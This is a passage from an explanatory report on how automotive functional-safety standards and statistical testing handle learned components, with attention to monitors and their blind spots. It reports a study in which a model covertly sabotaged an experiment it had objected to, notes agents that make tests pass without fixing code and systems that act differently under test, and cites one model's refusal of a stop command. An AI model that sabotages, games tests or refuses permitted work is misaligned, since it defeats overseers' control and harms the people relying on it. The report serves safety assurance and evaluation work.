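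A test of the whole vehicle could expose the problem if testers measure the true distance with a separate instrument and the car follows too closely during the test. ISO 26262 allows for this, since testers at the top of the V check the safety goal itself. Salay and colleagues are therefore right that the hazard fits the standard, but engineers who follow the standard may not find the cause.

Their argument works less well for goal misgeneralization. Suppose the penalty depends on the true distance, but the car has trained only behind cars and trucks. It learns to keep its distance from wide objects and then follows a motorcycle too closely. The reward was correct and every part works. Salay and colleagues would count a faulty training set as a fault, but every training set is incomplete, so that label could be applied after any accident and wouldn't help anyone predict one. ISO 21448 instead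 treats such gaps as functional insufficiencies, which can exist without a fault.

Part-by-part analysis is also poorly suited to behavior that emerges when parts are combined. Abbaspour and colleagues point to an alternative, system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts model the controllers, sensors, human operators and surroundings together and look for control actions that would be unsafe. This can reveal a harmful interaction even if no part has failed, but only if the analysts include that interaction in their model.

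### The risk of a QM rating

Most of this scrutiny applies only to parts with an ASIL. ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for a function rated QM, so its developers may conclude that a learned component within it needs no safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues consider this a common mistake and illustrate it with hands-off driving, a feature that steers the car on certain motorways while the driver supervises.

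In their example, the car is on a road that resembles a nearby motorway. A learned component wrongly locates the car on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. The analysts rate unintended activation as S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and give a rating of QM. They note that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe.

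A rating one step higher on any scale would have made the hazard ASIL A. The controllability rating is questionable because drivers may not know the exact conditions for using the feature, and they have just taken their hands off the wheel after the car signaled that they could. ISO 21448 would require analysts to examine the same case further because both severity and controllability are above zero.

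The exposure rating is also a problem. ISO 26262 can demand less rigor for rare situations because a random malfunction is unlikely to coincide with one. But the situation itself may cause a learned error. A component that has learned to recognize wide, divided roads instead of motorways may fail every time the car uses a wide, divided road that isn't a motorway.

Abbaspour and colleagues constructed this example and assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so it shows a gap in the classification but doesn't measure how often people get hurt. They also derive requirements for the component, which must be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first requirement would allow 1,800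 errors in that time, and the second only one. A developer who tested only for 99 percent accuracy could therefore miss the much stricter limit.

### Limiting harm without finding the cause

Defenders of functional safety can reply that engineers need not find a wrong goal if a separate mechanism stops it from doing harm. An independent safety mechanism is a simpler device or program that keeps a system's actions within fixed limits. Programmers can write it conventionally, so engineers can specify it fully, inspect the code and use every technique in the standard. The safety argument then does not depend on understanding the learned component.

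The approach also covers causes that nobody predicted. A mechanism that brakes when the car gets too close will work whether the radar is broken, the reward is wrong or two learned components interact badly. It works even if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, because the limit applies to what the system does in use. Ford's brakes are a conventional example. Drivers could still stop after the booster shut down, even though the engineers had not foreseen the cause.

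Salay and colleagues recommend such a "safety envelope", in which a learned component may choose only among actions known to be safe. According to TR 5469, a system that can tolerate failures is also preferable to one that relies only on better AI. It suggests a conventional backup controller, a supervisor that limits the component's outputs, or several components that check each other. In some systems, the backup can be as simple as switching off the power.

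ISO 26262 also allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent parts, which it calls ASIL decomposition. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose pairing a learned component in an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B. The standard allows ASIL D to be split only into C and A, B and B, or D and QM, so a monitor at ASIL B is enough only if the learned component also meets at least ASIL B. If developers cannot show that the learned component satisfies any ASIL, the monitor has to meet ASIL D on its own.

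A calculation for the car that follows too closely shows how such a mechanism could work. Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 6 m/s², and the mechanism needs 0.3 seconds to react. The second car needs a gap of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁) = 9 + 75 − 56.25 = 27.75 meters,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a₂ the braking of the car behind and a₁ that of the car ahead. The terms are the distance traveled before the brakes work, the braking distance of the second car and the braking distance of the first.

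Engineers should not assume that the learned controller will behave safely during those 0.3 seconds. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the necessary gap grows to about 31 meters. Engineers could add 2 meters for measurement error and have the mechanism start braking when the gap falls to 33 meters. Without the mechanism, the controller might close the gap to 20 meters. If the car ahead then braked hard, the second car would hit it at about 35 km/h, even if it began braking within 0.3 seconds.

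The formula contains nothing about goals, rewards or training data, which is the strength of the approach. But the mechanism needs its own way of measuring distance. If it uses the same radar that the car has learned to mislead, the mechanism may read 50 meters when the gap is 20 and do nothing.

Engineers also have to choose which conditions to allow for. If the second car can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because of worn tires on a damp road, the basic formula gives a gap of about 65 meters. Other drivers would keep moving into a space that large. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component. Engineers can make the limit depend on the state of the road and tires, but then the mechanism also has to measure that state.

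### A test of a monitor

Yang and Wang of National Taiwan University tested a related idea with their Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write safety rules in a mathematical language for signals that change over time, and a program turns the rules into a monitor. The monitor checks a learned component's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. When it detects a violation, it can trigger a response such as an emergency stop.

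The researchers used a ready-made pedestrian detector, YOLOv4, in a driving simulator. Their rule covered any object the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 meters ahead. While the object remained there, the detector had to report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the images. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the detector.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor gave no false alarms. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. In another 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this catch rate, calculated with the same method, is about 79 to 99 percent.

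In one of the cases the monitor caught, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 successive images. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and detected the error because someone so close could not have left the area. In both cases the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover because it dealt only with low or unsteady confidence.

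Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that the detector must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has labels showing which objects are pedestrians. A monitor on the road lacks those labels and would need another detector to identify pedestrians.

The catch rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers identified the detector's failures with the same rule they built into the monitor. The figure therefore partly measures whether the monitor applies its own rule correctly. As worded, the rule would not cover a pedestrian whom the detector had never recognized, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME is only as good as its specifications. The experiment also tested only whether the monitor detected failures, not whether an emergency stop would have prevented a collision. It does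 show that a lightweight monitor can detect some failures that the learned component does not report.

### Harms without a simple limit

The braking limit works because an instrument can measure distance, engineers can calculate the necessary gap, and braking is usually a safe response. For many harms, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

A rule such as "never drive toward a pedestrian at more than 20 km/h" is harder to enforce, because the mechanism has to recognize pedestrians, which is the task that led engineers to use machine learning. A cruder rule could cover every object ahead, but the car would then also brake for plastic bags. The National Academies committee describes the same circularity for the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. If a car may drive itself only in good weather, something has to detect bad weather, and a learned detector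 will sometimes be wrong.

A learned component may not notice unfamiliar inputs, because deep learning systems tend to represent only the features they need for their training task. If a feature never varied in training, the system may not notice when it changes. The committee finds that developers cannot check before deployment whether the training data varied in all the important ways. It also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training favors common cases over rare ones.

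TR 5469 includes an example of specification gaming in which each action is permissible. A camera that sweeps an area is rewarded for detecting people, so it learns to follow the people it has already found and may miss something critical elsewhere. If an engineer required it to cover the whole area every 30 seconds, the camera might scan the area quickly and return to the same people. TR 5469 suggests using a separate system to verify the reward claims, or basing the reward on the desired outcome. Both remedies require someone to measure that outcome, which is harder than limiting a camera's angle.

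A language model's harmful output may involve no physical quantity that engineers can limit. They can keep a coding agent in a closed environment and block its access to payment systems or customer records. This prevents some serious harms but does not show whether the agent fixed a program or merely made the test pass. A filter can block certain words, but whether an answer is flattery depends on what it means and whether it is true.

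Limits on individual systems may not prevent harm from many systems acting together. Yang and Wang suggest capping the financial exposure that an automated trading program can build up in five minutes. The cap could protect the firm that uses the program, but it would not necessarily prevent a crash if hundreds of firms' programs sold at the same time, each within its own cap.

Sometimes there is no safe action to fall back on. Cutting the power may be safe for a robot arm, but not for a car in the fast lane. Handing control to a person can also make things worse. TR 5469 describes a driver who does not know the road is icy, does not understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

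### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 allow

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. To help engineers decide where they can use AI, it sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models are likely to belong to Class II or III.

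The Bureau of Indian Standards edition shows how the answer also depends on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system without automated decisions, for example for diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the resulting function |
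| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation |

At level D, engineers can use any class of AI and apply existing methods to the rest of the system. At every other level, Class II needs additional requirements and Class III has no accepted solution. The AI may continue to learn in use only at level D. The guidance therefore supports relying on independent safety mechanisms, but only where they are actually separate from the AI.

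The car that follows too closely would probably not qualify for level D, even with an excellent braking mechanism, because TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. Suppose the mechanism fails once in every 100,000 times that it has to brake. With a normal controller, it has to brake once in 1,000 hours, so it fails about once in 100 million hours. If a controller with a wrong goal keeps driving up to the limit, and the mechanism has to brake ten times an hour, it fails about once in 10,000 hours, which makes the risk 10,000 times higher. Engineers therefore have to monitor how often the mechanism acts, and treat frequent braking as a sign that something is wrong with the learned component.

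*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design for level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and helps operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown uses conventional safety logic instead of the AI, so a wrong prediction could mislead the operators but cannot disable the shutdown.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a description of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI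 system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Companies are to use them together with existing functional safety standards.

Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still lists TS 22440 as a committee draft.

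## SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800: unsafe behavior without a fault

A car that drives into potholes at full speed may comply with ISO 26262. If nobody wrote a requirement to slow down on damaged roads, the car isn't malfunctioning when it keeps its speed, and engineers who follow the standard have no deviation to analyze. This example comes from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

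As ISO (2022) explains, ISO 26262 assumes that a system's intended functionality is safe and covers only faults that make the system depart from it. But a car that relies on cameras and radar can be dangerous without any fault. It may misread the road, cope badly with small changes in sensor input, or make a decision that surprises other people. ISO 21448 covers these problems, which ISO considers especially relevant to machine learning, and explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted test methods.

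### How the SOTIF method works

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification, as when engineers describe the following distance incompletely and the car drives too close to the one ahead, or in the performance, as when a camera cannot see far enough. Neither kind causes harm until a triggering condition occurs. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made it mistake that sign for a car.

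An accident may require several such conditions at once. Suppose a car steers itself on the highway while the driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident would require one condition that makes the car steer wrongly, another that makes the camera miss a distracted driver, and a driver who is distracted at that moment. Analysts therefore have to look for weaknesses in both the steering and the supervision.

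They sort scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2: engineers change the system and test it again |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3: testers search for scenarios nobody has listed |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) depicts the procedure as a loop. Engineers specify the function, identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They can derive that limit from accident statistics or from something drivers already cope with. For a lane-keeping system, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering movement with the effect of a gust of wind.

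If the risk is too high, the analysts look for triggering conditions and judge how the system would respond to each. Where the response is unacceptable, engineers modify the function, for example by improving a sensor, restricting where the function works, handing control to the driver or making misuse harder. They then repeat the analysis with the new specification.

In verification, testers check the system in the known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they look for unknown ones in simulations, on test tracks and on long drives. They add each one they find to the known scenarios, and it may lead to another modification. The company then decides whether to release the system based on an estimate of the residual risk, which raises the statistical question of how much driving is enough. After release, the company continues to watch for incidents, a step that ISO added in the 2022 edition.

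### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving software, was approaching at 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her at 39 mph, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

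The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough for the car to stop. At 45 mph a car covers more than 110 meters in that time, and it can stop in about 34 meters if it brakes at 6 m/s². But Smart Cities Dive (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the software to react to jaywalkers. *Blind Spot* reports that the software kept changing its classification of the woman and reset its tracking each time. It therefore failed to recognize that she was moving into the car's path, and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

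Even then, if the car had braked hard, at 6 m/s² from 40 mph over the remaining distance, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Uber's design did not use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It relied on the human operator, who was looking down toward a cell phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

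The SOTIF method suits this case well. The specification was insufficient because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and a person doing so was the triggering condition. The operator's inattention was a foreseeable misuse that Uber did too little to prevent. People cross roads mid-block every day, so analysts could easily have put the scenario in area 2, and testers could have staged it with a dummy and a bicycle. The NTSB described the risk from the system's limitations as anticipated, but Uber failed to manage it.

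Uber later modified the function and told investigators that its new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This was Uber's own estimate for a scenario it already knew about. Uber also re-enabled Volvo's warning and braking systems, which added protection independent of its own software.

The crash is weaker evidence that the method would have worked at Uber. ISO published the first version of ISO 21448 only in 2019, and the Uber unit had neither a formal safety plan nor a separate safety division. The missing provision was also relatively easy to find, because a reviewer could have asked the programmers what the software did about jaywalkers, but nobody can reliably find out what a trained network does by asking it.

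### A lane-keeping system that follows the car ahead

Suppose a carmaker trains a lane-keeping system on recordings of careful human drivers. The written requirement is to stay between the lane markings. Where the markings are worn, most of the recordings show another car ahead, and that car nearly always stays in its lane. The system learns to use the markings when they are clear and to follow the car ahead when they are faint. Its steering meets the requirement until the car ahead leaves the lane where the markings are faint.

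The analysts are right to start by listing "leaves the lane unintentionally" as a hazard. Werling and colleagues recommend a simple limit on steering force for this kind of system, so that it can never swerve violently. The car can still drift out of its lane, but a driver can usually correct that. Engineers would probably rate the remaining hazard QM under ISO 26262 and deal with it under ISO 21448. They might accept one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours and check that rate in road tests.

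The analysts next list the triggering conditions: worn markings, low sun, rain and trucks that hide the markings. On a track with worn markings and a car ahead, the system steers almost perfectly. The analysts conclude that it recognizes faint paint well, but it is actually following the other car.

In validation, the system drives 10,000 kilometers on motorways. If the markings are worn on 1 percent of the road and the car ahead leaves the lane every 20 kilometers, the two coincide about once every 2,000 kilometers, or five times during the test. Each time, the system starts to follow the other car out of the lane and the test driver corrects it, so the test reveals the hazardous behavior.

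The engineers may still misunderstand why the car leaves its lane. All five departures in the log happened on roads with worn markings, so the obvious explanation is that the system can't see the markings well enough. The engineers collect thousands more recordings from such roads. If the cars ahead in these recordings also stay in their lane, training will again reward the system for following them. A retest on worn markings will then go well unless the car ahead leaves its lane.

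To find the cause, someone has to compare the five departures with the many stretches of worn road where the system drove properly, and notice what the car ahead did. The engineers can then add recordings in which the car ahead leaves the lane. They could also switch the function off and hand control to the driver wherever the markings are worn. That would work even if they had misdiagnosed the cause, as long as the system reliably recognizes worn markings. If they release the system, the cars should record the path of the car ahead as well as their own position, so that later incidents are harder to misread.

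### Is a wrong learned goal a functional insufficiency?

ISO's definitions can support either answer. The introduction to ISO 21448 supports including learned goals, because it names unexpected behavior from decision-making algorithms as a cause of hazards. An insufficiency may also remain unknown for part of a system's life, and the term covers gaps in requirements that engineers derive from the main specification. For the lane-keeping system, those derived requirements would include requirements for the training data. If nobody required recordings in which the car ahead leaves the lane, the specification was incomplete, and the gap contributed to the hazard.

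On the other hand, a performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, and ISO's examples are limits on computing, perception range and actuation. The lane-keeping system may be able to stay in its lane. Goal misgeneralization is by definition a failure of a system that could have achieved the intended goal. The written specification, "stay between the lane markings", was also right. ISO 21448 does mention goals, and gives staying between the markings as an example, but it treats them as part of the functionality that developers intend. That language is hard to apply to a goal the developers never chose.

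The first reading is more convincing because the standard defines an insufficiency by its contribution to hazardous behavior, whatever its internal cause. Specification gaming fits even more easily, since a badly chosen reward is almost literally an insufficient specification. But the second reading raises a practical difficulty. Engineers looking for limitations will naturally test the conditions in which a system performs badly, such as glare or fog, but a system with a wrong goal may perform at its best just before it does something dangerous.

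Two things mainly determine whether the search finds the trigger, and the first is how often the trigger occurs. Cars leave their lane frequently, so ordinary test drives would reveal the invented system's unsafe behavior. If the system went wrong only behind a car that was drifting onto the shoulder with engine trouble, testers might drive a million kilometers without seeing the problem.

The other is whether anyone has made the relevant circumstance a variable in the tests. A plan that covers every pair of listed conditions would combine worn markings with a car ahead leaving its lane, if both were listed. It could still miss a trigger that required a third condition, such as an empty neighboring lane. And if the analysts treated the car ahead only as something that hides the markings, they might always keep it in its lane, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level.

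### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both car standards to AI. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that optimizes its own performance. ISO acknowledges that the applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on helping each project build its own safety argument, together with a life cycle for the AI system and its data.

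*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the life cycle with a trained model that estimates the charge in a car battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to runaway heating. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole function under ISO 26262 and assign some of them to the AI system, where ISO/PAS 8800 applies. A simple monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. If the monitor can't handle every way the model might fail, the model itself has to meet some of the safety requirements.

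If developers cannot find suitable data, or cannot show that the model meets a requirement, they have to reconsider the system around it, perhaps by restricting its operating conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues note that insufficiencies found during operation are one recommended source of new AI safety requirements. After release, a company may have to retrain, revalidate and reapprove the model.

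The data have their own life cycle, in which developers analyze how a dataset could make the system unsafe, write requirements for it, check the finished data against them and maintain the dataset afterward. This may be the most useful addition for the three failures. Before training, developers of the lane-keeping system could count how often the car ahead leaves the lane in their recordings. If the count were near zero, they would know that training can't distinguish staying in the lane from following the car ahead. They would still have to think of counting it, but they wouldn't have to wait for a rare event on the road.

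Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 begins too late, because it excludes hazard and risk analysis and assumes that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component. In BMW's experience, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do this for a car whose driver isn't watching the road.

The lane-keeping system shows why the step is difficult. Suppose it is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours and interprets ten camera images a second, or 36 million images in that time. One error in 36 million images would be the wrong limit, because a single misread image barely moves the steering wheel, while a second of consistent errors could take the car out of its lane. To set a sensible target, engineers need to know how errors cluster and how the rest of the car responds to them.

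When an attentive driver supervises the system, engineers can avoid much of this work by testing the whole vehicle. BMW's system drives without that supervision in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so the company combined redundant sensors with large simulations. Its framework builds on ISO/PAS 8800 and supported the system's regulatory approval. The missing step is therefore feasible, at least under those narrow conditions, but a company has to supply its own method.

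### SMIRK: a complete safety case for a small system

Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a learned component in 2022, using a draft of ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Their system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A radar detects an object in the car's path, and a neural network uses a camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, which they call a safety cage, compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

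The team chose a simple operating domain. The car drives on a rural road at no more than 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The team published all of them, along with the code and 185 gigabytes of data.

Engineers from a different company checked the detector on 208,884 images that the developers had not used and concluded that it met every requirement. For pedestrians within 80 meters, the combined system reached 94.4 percent accuracy against a target of 93 percent, and its rate of false detections was well below the limit.

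That conclusion doesn't fully hold, as readers can check in the public safety case. One requirement is that the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image in 99 percent of five-image sequences, which allows 1 percent of sequences to fail. The published assessment applies a limit of 3 percent instead. The combined system failed in 2.3 percent of sequences, so it meets the 3 percent limit but not the original requirement.

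The safety cage caused most of these failures. It cut false detections within 80 meters from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About nine in ten of the additional misses involved a construction worker, the only adult man in this set of images. His clothes were probably too different from those of the three people in the training data. The safety cage kept rejecting any object it had rejected once, so a single mistake could prevent the car from braking at all.

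The team also ran 25 scenarios with the whole simulated car. SMIRK immediately recognized the pedestrian and started to brake in all of them, but in two it still hit the pedestrian. In the worse case, someone was running toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 meters per second. Both runs passed because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake, so a system that had learned to brake too late would also have passed.

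The 25 scenarios came from 2,430 possible combinations. Borg and colleagues describe them as covering every pair of conditions, but six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, more than the number of scenarios. Only one scenario had a pedestrian heading straight for the car, and it had the worse collision.

SMIRK's training also nearly produced a wrong goal. Nothing appears on a simulated road unless someone puts it there, so a detector can do well by reporting anything that stands out from the background. The team had to add images of cylinders before the detector could distinguish people from simple shapes. A real road has far more objects that a detector could confuse with people, and Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

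The safety case therefore shows that a team can link each claim to a test and let outsiders find the weak points. It offers little evidence that the detector would be safe on a road, and even in the simulator, the case could be only as good as the criteria it used.

### Value alignment and spoken commands

Carmakers have begun to consider language models for controlling vehicles. These models are harder to assess than SMIRK, because the carmaker usually buys one from an AI developer and has no control over its training data. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses part of the problem in a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behavior that fits human values and what people intend the system to do. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, identify five suggested methods and relate them to language models:

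| Method | What it could mean for a language model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Testers try to provoke harmful behavior, in general or in the car |
| Ethical framework | Reviewers assess whether the use is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Developers write instructions that tell the model how to behave |
| Reward modeling | Developers train the model further on human or AI feedback |
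| Robustness testing | Testers check how reliably the model does a well-defined task |

These methods are reasonable, but they leave the difficult choices to the company. Adversarial testers can find a wrong goal if they think of a situation that reveals it. Reward modeling can correct a goal, but it can also teach the model to please whoever gives the feedback. It is also expensive, and usually only the AI developer can do it. Written instructions are the easiest method for a carmaker, but they rely on the model to follow them, and critics object that this means trusting the same system whose behavior is in question.

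Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an existing open-source program. A speech recognizer turns the driver's words into text, a language model interprets the text, and the program runs one of several driving scripts, such as "stop" or "change lane to the left". They tried four language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. They spoke 30 commands to each model, ten for highways, ten for intersections and ten for parking.

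The study compared the scripts the models chose with a baseline that picks a script by keyword. Out of 30 commands, GPT-5.2 matched the baseline on 21, Gemini on 19, Claude on 18 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 17. These figures don't measure correctness. For example, the baseline and all four models chose a lane change to the left for "Please speed up". The differences are also too small to rank the models on so few commands.

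The individual errors are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", three of the four models chose the stop script, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, replied that it could not assist with that request. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a value-alignment failure, since developers train chatbots to decline some requests and this one declined a request that mattered for safety. That is plausible, but a single refusal can't show whether the model had learned an overly broad rule or had misunderstood its task.

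Another error arose from how the parts worked together. In the test of Claude, the speech recognizer returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the program still chose to change lanes to the left. An engineer who tested the language model only with correctly transcribed commands would not have found this error.

The models were also slow. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to action, and a car at 100 km/h travels 86 meters in that time. In the worst case, the system with Gemini took 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues consider delays a problem under ISO 21448, since a correct action may come too late even when there is no fault.

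They then tried to write a safety case for the risk that misalignment or delay makes the car steer too late, but it has several gaps. A carmaker would have to choose a suitable model without knowing how the developer trained it, and methods for doing so remain largely untested. It would have to train the model further for driving, because all the models repeatedly disagreed with the baseline. It would also need a monitor for misaligned behavior, and the researchers found it unclear how one would work. The safety case doesn't cover the refused stop, their clearest example of misalignment, because the hazard they chose concerns steering.

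The keyword baseline correctly chose "stop" for that command, so engineers could simply let a conventional rule handle the word before the language model receives it, or give the driver a stop button. Neither would help with a remark such as "The front vehicle is weird", for which three models changed lanes and one adjusted the speed. Testers cannot judge those responses until someone decides what the driver wanted the car to do.

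## How much testing can show

Once someone has decided what counts as a failure, testers can count failures. A company whose product gets through every trial would like to conclude that it is safe to use, and that conclusion rests on four premises:

- The trials are independent, so each one adds new evidence.
- They resemble the situations in which people will use the product.
- Testers recognize a failure when it happens.
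- The system stays the same after the test, and behaves in use as it did in the test.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can ask which value of p would make a clean record happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

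For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is 1 percent. The confidence refers to the method, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 test campaigns of that length would end without a failure.

Small samples therefore prove little. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 language models in a simulated AI company, where each ran an experiment it had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and one other model acted covertly once. The other ten never did so in 20 runs each. For any one of those ten, the exact formula gives only an upper bound of about 14 percent on the rate of covert sabotage in that scenario.

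Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

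A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would drive that far without a death only one time in 20. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Waymo's crash statistics now cover close to 275 million miles, but its cars drove those miles in service, not before release.

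Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a more general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The most critical systems in an aircraft are allowed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

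Combining less reliable programs does not avoid this problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume the failures are unrelated, since experiments had shown that separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To confirm that the two programs almost never fail together, testers would have to run them together for about as long as it would take to test a single program to the same reliability.

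Software may still be that reliable. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish this by running the software, so engineers need other evidence, such as a review of the code against its specification. Engineers can get much less evidence of that kind for a learned component.

The number n also has to count independent trials, and a detector's errors can cluster. If a million camera images come from 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector's failures last for a whole encounter, the test contains only 10,000 independent trials. A test with no failures then supports an upper limit of about 3 failures in 10,000 encounters, which is much weaker than 3 in a million images.

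### A trigger that appears once in a million cases

Suppose a bank uses a learned component to carry out payment requests. The component pays the wrong person whenever the customer has saved two payees in the same city whose account numbers end in the same four digits. This trigger appears in one request per million, and the component handles all other requests correctly.

Testers draw 100,000 past requests at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

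1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 9.5 percent.

So in more than nine out of ten such tests, the component makes no mistakes, and the testers correctly conclude that it fails in fewer than 3 out of 100,000 requests. But if the bank handles a million requests a day, the component will pay the wrong person about once a day. The testers' conclusion is also compatible with nearly 30 wrong payments a day. The testers would have needed about 3 million requests to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the trigger even once.

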